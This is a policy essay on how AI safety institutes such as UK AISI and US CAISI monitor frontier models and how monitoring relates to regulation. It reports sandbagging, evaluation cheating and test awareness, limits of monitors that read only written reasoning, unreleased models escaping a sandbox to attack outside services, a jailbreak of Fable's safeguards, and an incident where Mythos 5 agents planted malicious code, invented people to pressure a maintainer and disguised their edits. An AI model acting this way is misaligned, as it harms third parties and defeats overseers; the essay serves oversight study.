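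IFP divides the necessary skills into software engineering and research taste, which is the ability to decide which experiments are worth running. The evidence is better for software engineering. Anthropic found that its models now significantly outperform people at making AI training run faster when both have the same amount of time. For research taste, IFP cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The gap is large, but the comparison group was only two people, and Anthropic both ran the experiment and sells the models.

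There is less evidence that this automation has sped up overall AI progress. Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP reports both findings and concludes that policymakers are poorly equipped to measure the pace of these changes, and that open letters and companies' private studies are not sufficient evidence. Predictions vary too. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, while a simple METR model predicts that more than 99% of research tasks will be automated in 2032.

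In their letter of 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote that AI able to improve itself with no people in the process "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, responded by calling for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI.

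The point about safety techniques is the easiest to defend, since nobody can test a safeguard on a model that doesn't exist yet. AISI's own results also give little reason to expect safety to improve automatically as models do. Its Trends Report found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks on its safeguards. Resistance depended on how much work the developer had put into the defences. The point about recursive self-improvement depends much more on evidence from inside the companies, which is another reason to want better figures than those they choose to publish.

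### Open-weight and foreign models

The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to count the time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of the first open model that matches its score. The Trends Report put the lag at four months on a collection of general benchmarks and eight months on METR's time horizons. AISI suggests that the two figures may differ because developers tune open models for well-known benchmarks, or because open models are worse at long tasks. Either would be a good reason not to rely on a popular benchmark to measure the lag.

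A lag can be measured only after an open model catches up, so the average lag leaves out closed models that are still ahead. If one of them turns out to be unusually hard to match, the average will have been too low. An institute can partly correct for this by also publishing how long each unmatched model has been ahead.

In 2026, AISI found that the gap between open and closed models in cyber skills had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. A few months can make a substantial difference. If the best models' time horizon doubles every five months, it is about 2.6 times as long as that of a model seven months behind, but only about 1.7 times as long as that of a model four months behind. These figures assume that the doubling time holds and that the open model is as good at long tasks as the earlier closed model it matches.

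A foreign company's unreleased models are much harder to assess than its open-weight ones. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies improve their collection and analysis on foreign AI development. Testing open-weight models still helps, because each new release shows roughly what its developer could do some months earlier.

### What can mislead the monitor

When a test saturates, the institute loses its measure of progress just when it most needs one. This happened to AISI's cyber suite in the spring of 2026. AISI says that without the token cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate time horizons. It kept the cap, which lowered the models' scores but allowed it to compare them with older models. That was a reasonable way to preserve the trend line, but the results understate what the models can do. AISI is building harder ranges, including some with active defences. It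 will also need many more long tasks and will have to time more experts on them, which is slow and expensive when each attempt takes a day or more.

Weak elicitation means failing to draw out what a model can do. Results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and break a job into steps. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model, which raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach the same performance. Because the model had not changed, an institute could easily have mistaken the improvement for progress in AI, or missed it by not working on the scaffold.

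AISI also admits that it often can't fine-tune the models it tests and doesn't give them as much computing power as they could use. Its cyber ranges allow up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap in the narrow suite, and it thinks performance would probably keep improving with more. Recent models benefit the most from extra tokens, so a fixed cap can hold them back more than older models and make progress look slower than it is. UK AISI confirmed in mid-2026 that raising the caps changes how fast frontier capability appears to grow.

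In the hospital example, if an institute estimates the time horizon at half its true value, its estimate is one doubling behind. With d = 5, one doubling takes five months, so the hospitals will be ready 2.4 months too late instead of 2.6 months early.

Models may also behave differently when tested. The most worrying possibility is sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Models can do this when told to, and AISI found that some can do it subtly. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming on its own initiative, although in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search used an automated monitor that could read only what the models wrote, so it might have missed a model that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning. AISI has also tried probes that look for signs of deception in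 a model's internal activity. These worked well on small models, but both methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task.

Disguising a test from a capable agent is hard. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute running it and one of the operators, and pieced together a partial history of the institute's research. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can raise scores and sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, lowers them, so a monitor can't assume that the true capability is higher than the measured one. Someone has to read the transcripts, or at least check a sample after a second model has read them.

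An institute can check its test results against events outside the laboratory. Woollacott reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. This fits the test results, though some of the increase could be due to victims getting better at recognising such attacks. AISI also classified more than 1,000 publicly listed tools for connecting AI systems to financial services, and found that between December 2024 and July 2025 a growing share of new ones allowed agents to take actions such as transferring assets. Such evidence can't replace testing, but a model that cheats or sandbags in a test can do little to distort it.

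An institute may never have seen the most capable models. Companies use new models internally before they release them, and a company that has automated much of its research has a reason to keep its best model for itself. IFP warns that this automation could widen the gap between companies' internal models and public ones. In July 2026, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an internal sandbox, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An institute that tested only released models could not have measured that capability beforehand.

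The institute should also subtract from the warning time every month that a company uses a model before the institute gets it. The hospital example had 2.6 months to spare, so three months of internal use would leave none. To make this correction, the institute needs to know when the company began using its best model, which is a much smaller request than asking for the model itself.

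## How does monitoring differ from regulation?

An institute can ask a company when it began using its best model. The request is monitoring if the company may refuse without penalty, but it becomes regulation if the law punishes refusal, even though the company can still build and release whatever it likes.

The powers a government could give a public body over AI developers form a rough ladder:

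| Power | What the body may do | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Test released models, plus any others that developers lend it | Nothing |
| Advise | Tell ministers and developers what it found | Nothing |
| Publish | Tell everyone | Nothing, though customers may ask awkward questions |
| Demand information | Order a developer to report incidents, test results or dates | Answer truthfully |
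| Require a test | Order a developer to provide a model | Provide it, but release it whatever the result |
| Delay a release | Hold a model back for a set time, or until the developer fixes a fault | Wait |
| Forbid it | Keep a model off the market or withdraw it | Comply, or go to court |

A body that observes, advises and publishes is monitoring. It becomes a regulator when it can demand information, because it can then order a developer to act. AISI can't give such orders, but the EU's AI Office can.

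A government can restrict access to AI models without first making testing mandatory. In June 2026, CAISI's testing was voluntary for companies, yet its parent department, Commerce, barred all foreign nationals from two models with immediate effect.

### When a voluntary test is hard to refuse

The easiest way to tell whether a test is really voluntary is to see what happens to a company that declines it. If a national health service buys chatbots only from companies whose models an institute has tested, a company that wants the contract will take the test even though no law requires it. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state as an example of how a standard adopted for one purpose can quickly change what the whole market expects.

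President Trump's Executive Order 14409 invites developers to show powerful models to the federal government up to 30 days before releasing them to other early users, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Writing about the order, the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become "de facto standards of care" once most of an industry has joined. If a company skipped a test that all its rivals took and its model then helped someone attack a bank, it would have a hard time defending that decision in court.

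Officials can also use laws written for other purposes. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. He told Congress in July 2026 that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026). That gives companies good reason to treat the path as compulsory.

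### Should the monitor be separate?

Developers will probably speak more openly to a body that can't punish them. OpenAI lent AISI models with their guardrails removed, but it would have had good reason to refuse if AISI could have used the test results to block the next launch.

A separate monitor can also change its methods quickly. When AISI's cyber tests became too easy, it could start building harder ones without asking anyone. If the law had required models to pass the old tests to get a licence, AISI would probably have had to consult the industry first, and companies whose models passed would have had a reason to object.

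Finally, a monitor has no past approvals to defend. A regulator that has approved a model will be embarrassed if it later finds the model dangerous, so it may check less thoroughly. AISI has never certified a model as safe, so it has little to lose by reporting that a model is more dangerous than it had thought.

The case against separating monitoring from regulation is that nobody has to act on what the monitor finds. Transformer notes that neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI. The UK government expected AISI's work to "inform our regulatory framework", but as of December 2026 Britain has no dedicated AI law.

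The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, made this case early and forcefully in *Safety first?* (2024), published six months after AISI opened. By then, three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it had requested to their latest models before release. Where AISI had access, it could usually only send prompts to the model and could not inspect the training data. The think tank also argued that evaluations could not establish that a model was safe, because developers can train on the test questions or change the model after the test, and because safety depends on where and how people use a product.

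The think tank compared the arrangement to testing new drugs by the manufacturer's own standards, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It wanted AISI to work with sector regulators, and Parliament to give them the power to compel access to models and training data and to block releases. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that the industry might have to pay a levy.

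The think tank thought evaluations were too weak to show that a model was safe, yet it wanted officials to block models based partly on those evaluations. It argued that approval powers would improve the tests, because a regulator that can refuse a product can also insist on better evidence. That is probably right about access and training data, but it doesn't help much with the problem that a model's safety depends on how it is used. A drug regulator approves a drug for a particular illness, but one company may use a general model to write poems and another to read X-rays. The comparison with drugs therefore works better for AI products than for the models underneath them.

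Voluntary access has worked better than the think tank feared. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave AISI early access to their main models of June 2026, and Transformer reports that both companies credit AISI in their safety documents with finding several vulnerabilities. The think tank also went too far in saying that testing is meaningful only when the law lets someone refuse approval, since OpenAI repaired many faults that AISI had no power to make it fix. But OpenAI was willing to fix those faults, and a voluntary system can't make a company fix faults it is unwilling to fix.

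The expected British AI bill never came. In August 2025 a think tank was still proposing tests for a bill that the government had not begun consulting on, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). Fourteen months later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government that still could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

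### The recall of Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and the company itself spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

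Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also stressed his concern about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Politico.

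On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

It is unclear how much CAISI's tests influenced the order. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Transformer, however, describes CAISI's role as peripheral and the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president.

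The timing supports Transformer's account. The government had already helped test Fable's safeguards, and nobody had stopped the launch. The new evidence came from Amazon, and the officials who pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model cited a National Security Agency review of it as "proof", according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.

The two sides also disagreed about what Amazon had found. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. These accounts can't both be right, and a published test by CAISI could have done much to resolve the disagreement.

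CAISI later tested both the original safeguards and a new one, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and the new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the original ones justified a recall. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, so the public has only Anthropic's account of the researchers' view.

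Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after various agency heads approved the changes. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his notice, which cited the export-control bureau's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented". CAISI's tests may therefore have contributed more to ending the recall than to starting it.

The legal basis was new. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. The Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to companies that export chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had said in three earlier advisory opinions that using cloud software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

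The best argument for acting this way is speed. Lutnick's letter arrived about a day after Jassy's warning, while writing a general rule could have taken months. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials believed, those months would have mattered. But Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the danger, which made it hard for the company to know what to fix. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it uses a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts". The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for something similar two years earlier.

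### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners, and the government approved each partner.

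OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but sources told Tom's Hardware that Lutnick had phoned its chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to release the model publicly without approval. Such a call would have been hard to ignore two weeks after the Fable letter.

CAISI had a clearer job this time. It did additional testing during the limited release, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and the public launch followed two days later. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

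The government never published a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the test results, the meetings or the politics decided the matter. It asked for the delay even though, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the strongest version stayed below the company's own "critical" threshold for cyber capability. That version found bugs in the software behind two web browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

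Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called this "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, complained that it had no consistent rules (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He may be right, but a company that faces a ban without published criteria has all the burdens of regulation and can't plan for them.

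Because CAISI lacked regulatory power, other government officials did the regulating and could decide how much weight to give its tests.

### What Burnham did with AISI's letter

AISI's letter of 29 November 2026, which warned that AI capabilities could outpace human control, got attention at the very top of government. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had it published the next day and raised the danger with a committee of MPs that afternoon. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what Burnham wants other countries to agree to in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

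- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. He offered AISI's help to other countries and asked companies to be transparent. He had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their research.

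Burnham had announced in September, before the letter, that he would use the G20 presidency to seek a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The letter probably made the plan more urgent and gave him evidence to show other governments.

None of these measures requires a developer to do anything with a model. The government plans binding rules in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require essential services such as hospitals and energy companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These rules would help defend against AI-enabled attacks without giving AISI any power over the companies that build the models. The government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

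The Manchester Compact could still lead to regulation. If countries made its principles binding, the second would create a power to demand information, and the third could create a power to require tests. The first is much harder to turn into a rule because nobody yet knows how to verify that people could control a far more capable model. Agreement will be difficult in any case. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

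### Letting a measurement trigger a duty

A law can connect monitoring to enforcement without giving both jobs to one body. Legislators choose a measurement, a threshold, and the duty a company takes on when its model passes that threshold. The institute measures the models, and a regulator acts against any company that ignores its duty.

Suppose a law covers any model that can complete at least half of a set of cyber tasks that take an expert a full day. The law requires the developer of such a model to give hospitals and banks 30 days to find and repair flaws in their own systems with it before anyone else gets access. The institute tests a new model and reports a score of 60%, and the 30 days begin. Nobody has to persuade a minister, and the company knew the rule when it started training.

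Executive Order 14409 sets a threshold for AI models, but the steps that follow when a model crosses it are voluntary. The threshold is also classified, and Ropes & Gray warns that developers may therefore not know in advance whether their models will cross it. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish a control based on technical parameters, once it has worked out which ones matter.

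A rule like this is only as good as the test behind it. In the example, a model that would complete 45% of all such tasks should escape the duty, and one that would complete 55% should not. But each will do somewhat better or worse on the particular tasks in the test. If the tasks are a random sample and the model tries each one once, the chances of a mistake are:

| Tasks in the test | Chance that the 45% model triggers the duty | Chance that the 55% model escapes it |
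|---|---|---|
| 6 | 56% | 26% |
| 40 | 32% | 21% |
| 400 | 3% | 2% |

With only six long tasks, as in AISI's cyber suite in May 2026, the rule would wrongly catch the weaker model more often than not. Trying each task ten times would reduce the effect of luck, but it wouldn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

Mistakes in either direction can do serious harm. If a dangerous model escapes, hospitals lose their 30 days. A ban triggered by a harmless model may cause disruption like that of the Fable recall, which for more than two weeks cut off a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

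The test may also measure the wrong thing. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could write the same exploit as Fable, then withdrawing Fable did little to stop attackers. After the recall, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. A common scale would help, though governments should be wary of letting companies define when their own products are dangerous.

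A rule that compares new models only with existing ones can also miss rapid growth that comes in small steps. For example, a rule might apply only to models with at least twice the time horizon of the best existing one. If horizons double every five months and a new model comes out every two, each model's horizon will be only about 32% longer than the last one's. None of them will be covered, even though horizons will grow more than fivefold in a year. The rule therefore needs a fixed threshold as well.

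If a score triggers a duty, a developer that used to help the institute get the most out of its model also has a reason to help less, or to train the model to score just below the threshold. The institute then loses some of the openness that was the main reason for keeping the monitor separate from the regulator.

These problems are much smaller if the duty is easy to meet. At a low threshold, a company could have to do no more than tell the institute about a model and provide it for testing. A release could be delayed only if the model reached a higher score and a second test confirmed it, and the law should say what the developer has to do to end the delay. A false alarm at the lower threshold would then lead to little more than some paperwork and a few weeks of testing.

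Regulation of recursive self-improvement needs an early trigger of this kind. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes AISI's warning that clear evidence of it "may only become available once it is already under way". A law triggered only by proof would take effect too late, so the first duty should apply on weaker evidence and be light, such as a regular report on which research tasks a company's staff still do themselves.

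## How does the British institute work?

AISI is the obvious body in Britain to take the measurements for such a law. The UK government turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into the institute in November 2023 and gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". That is a good mission for a monitor because, when a model does something alarming, outsiders can check whether AISI foresaw it.

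### A new department and new directors

For more than two and a half years, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026, Burnham broke up that department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, responsibility for AISI passes to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. The Cabinet Office also takes over AI strategy and efforts to increase the public sector's use of AI. The page on AISI's website with de Zoete and Burnikell's letter of 30 November still described the institute as part of DSIT.

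The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, called the creation of the old department, DSIT, a rare example of a reorganisation with a clear logic, because it put related policy areas in one place. AISI's move does bring it closer to the prime minister, and the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet. It also puts the people who test AI in the same department as people who promote it, but that problem already existed at DSIT, which was also trying to spread the use of AI.

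AISI's most important partner inside government is probably the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends Britain against cyber-attacks. Since the reorganisation, AISI and cyber policy have been in different departments. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic questioned in SC Magazine UK whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated, given how closely AISI and the NCSC need to work together.

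So far they seem to be managing. The NCSC helped AISI improve its test security in the late summer. By 12 October the two bodies were working out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. A dispute between the two departments over money or legislation would be a harder test of the relationship.

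Adam Beaumont was AISI's director in December 2025. Henry de Zoete had the job by September 2026, and by the end of November he and Nate Burnikell were both directors. Jade Leung, who helped to establish AISI and build its research programme, stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons. She became vice-chair and gave up her other full-time role as the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

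This turnover may have slowed AISI's response to Parliament. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that it had asked in July to meet AISI and had waited almost two months for confirmation. AISI was dealing with a change of department and a serious security incident that summer, which may explain the delay, but both were also good reasons for MPs to want a meeting.

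### Money and people

In its annual report, DSIT (2026) set aside £240 million for AISI over the four financial years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. DSIT published the figure eight days before the fact sheet announcing the department's break-up. The £240 million is about 0.4% of the department's research budget for those years, and a fifth of what it planned to give the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's average annual funding is roughly $80 million, close to the $84 million that IFP thinks CAISI would need for its full list of tasks.

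A four-year funding settlement lets AISI hire people and build test facilities without depending on yearly budget decisions. But the cyber time horizon would double about ten times in those four years at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026. Nobody knows whether that trend will last. If it does, harder tests will need more computing power and expert time, and the budget may be too small well before 2030.

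AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. £60 million divided by 100 is £600,000 each, but much of that has to pay for computing, grants, security and non-technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI pays lower salaries than private companies but credit it with attracting top technical people.

UK AISI calls itself "a startup in government". It tells recruits that it has substantial funding and computing resources, priority access to top models, and staff who used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The access probably matters a good deal to researchers who could earn more elsewhere. If so, an interruption like the 17-day one in autumn 2026 could eventually hurt recruitment as well as testing.

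### What AISI has achieved

The number ministers quote most often is "over 30 models tested". Narayan (2025) used it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, in October 2025. UK AISI gave the same figure in its review of the year that December, and so did DSIT in July 2026. AISI certainly tested new models in those nine months. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI and a few other organisations had been able to use Mythos and Fable before their launch (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The true total must therefore be higher, and the published figure can't show whether AISI is keeping up with the companies.

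The figures for vulnerabilities are vaguer. Narayan (2026) referred to "a large number" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from March. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report, say that testing before release found dozens. OpenAI's 2025 account is more useful because it explains what the company did about AISI's reports.

A bare total of vulnerabilities would not be very informative. Testers might disagree about whether a jailbreak that works in six languages is one vulnerability or six. A total also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as one that could help someone make a weapon. For each round of testing, AISI could instead publish how many serious flaws it reported, how many the developer fixed before release and how long the fixes took. It could do this without describing the flaws or naming the companies.

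DSIT had no good measure of AISI's performance either. It listed AISI under an outcome called "technology you can trust", but the only key indicator for that outcome was the percentage of adults who had seen potentially harmful content or behaviour online, a figure that AISI's work did not affect.

AISI influences other testers through Inspect, its free software for writing and running evaluations. The tester specifies the tasks, the tools the model may use and how to score its answers, and Inspect runs the test and records what happened. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. In June 2026 AISI released an "Engineering Playbook" with more of the software behind its evaluations.

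Sharing the Inspect software saves other institutes months of work and makes it easier for them to repeat each other's tests. But a mistake in Inspect could distort results in several countries at once, so somebody should occasionally run important tests with different software.

AISI's grants for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, are too new to judge by results. If the Alignment Project spent all of the £27 million it had in February 2026 on the 60 projects it was then funding, each would get an average of £450,000, enough to pay for a small team for a year or two.

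### The incident of July 2026

AISI's worst known failure happened during a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July, three days after the government announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office. To compare an existing simulated network with a new one, AISI gave AI agents a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and ran the test 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools.

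In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

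The report's figures give this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in about one run in five, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. AISI had also misconfigured some of the tasks, so the agent wrongly believed it had to go beyond the test to succeed. In other runs, though, agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

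The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence too. If their 44 runs were split evenly, each model had about nine. A model that misbehaves in one run out of five would still show no misbehavior in nine independent runs 13% of the time.

AISI's description of this as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" is too generous. A good test would have uncovered the behaviour without exposing strangers to it. AISI's general security monitoring took three days to detect it, and nobody had built monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI admits that in several cases only the vigilance of people outside the institute stopped the agents from succeeding.

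AISI also made a more worrying admission. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI knew more about this progress than almost anyone, since it had reported in May that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. But the people who decided how to run the July tests still relied on the old judgement.

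The AI Security Institute was unusually open afterwards, which lets other evaluators learn from the incident. In August it published a summary and a technical report, told GitHub, the site where the agents had tried to plant the code, and arranged for METR to review the incident independently, although the two had not yet settled the scope of the review. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which examines why Mythos 5 ignored the limits of its task. Anthropic also carried out its own analysis.

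AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

- Staff have to justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in this kind of test.
- Monitoring software watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
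- Test designers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task can be solved as intended.

None of these ideas was new to AISI. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the old arrangement can't have been the only practical one.

### A duty of safety

AISI decided for itself to pause, to publish and to bring in METR. That summer it was therefore judging its own conduct, much like the companies Sunak had complained were marking their own homework. All three decisions were good, but a future director could decide differently, perhaps with a minister who would rather avoid embarrassment.

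A body that tests dangerous systems needs its own safety duty, just as a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses has to keep them contained, however valuable its research is. AISI studies agents that can act on the internet, and it often receives them with some of their safeguards removed, so its mandate should also require containment. DSIT, the department in charge, should treat a test going wrong as one of its own risks. At the end of the financial year in March 2026, its register of ten principal risks included the collapse of a research university and outages of public websites, but none was specifically about AISI's tests.

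The duty could start with the three changes AISI has already made, so that nobody can quietly reverse them. Someone outside the evaluation team should have the power to stop a test. AISI should also have to review its precautions whenever it measures a large jump in capability, because it missed that step in July.

There should also be a deadline for reporting incidents. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about this one. It needed some of that time to search the other runs, and only one of them involved misbehaviour by an OpenAI model, but six days is still much longer than the 24 hours that hospitals and energy companies are due to get for reporting serious cyber-attacks. In October the government said it would also look at how operators could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Any such scheme should cover the government's own testers, who could report within a day that something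 had happened and fill in the details later.

Under strict containment, a model with no internet access may look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands, and a long approval process could use up the short time that AISI gets before a release. The pause also kept AISI from running its most dangerous cyber tests for roughly two months, while cyber capability was growing quickly. But that is mostly a reason to get the precautions right beforehand. A second such incident could lead to a longer pause, and companies might reasonably hesitate to lend AISI their next models.

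### Should AISI help private testers?

In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that AISI, which tests models before release, also become the anchor of Britain's AI assurance industry. AISI depends on the goodwill of American companies for its testing, and the White House had just shown how easily it could interrupt that work. Assurance firms check AI systems independently and give customers evidence that the systems do what their sellers claim.

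Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the industry has created 12,500 jobs in Britain and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. They cite a government estimate that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support, but that would be almost twentyfold growth in a few years, so the estimate deserves some scepticism. The case for AISI's involvement doesn't depend on the estimate, because hospitals and power companies will need someone to check the AI they buy, and AISI can't check all of it.

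AISI would first develop Inspect into a standard tool for the whole industry, which would spare new firms the cost of building their own. It would then help write requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which already accredits testing bodies in other fields, could certify the firms that meet them, and the government could buy from those firms. AISI could then keep to one of its founding principles, which is that it does not certify any model as safe. Ministers would still have to widen its mandate, because this work goes beyond security research.

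The main objection is that AISI has too few technical staff, whom Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its most critical asset and warn against overstretching. Suppose 50 firms each needed a month of an expert's time every year. With experts working about 11 months a year, that would occupy between four and five people, or less than 5% of AISI's technical staff. This looks manageable on average, but the work would fall on experienced people who also design the hardest frontier tests. If two companies finish new models in the same month, those people can't spend that month advising start-ups.

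Cavanaugh and Camilleri reply that running fewer pre-release tests would free up capacity. That would be a bad trade while AISI still has access to unreleased models, because few other organisations can combine such access with secret knowledge about weapons, whereas several could help a young firm improve its methods. The trade would make more sense if AISI lost access for good, and the assurance role is partly insurance against that.

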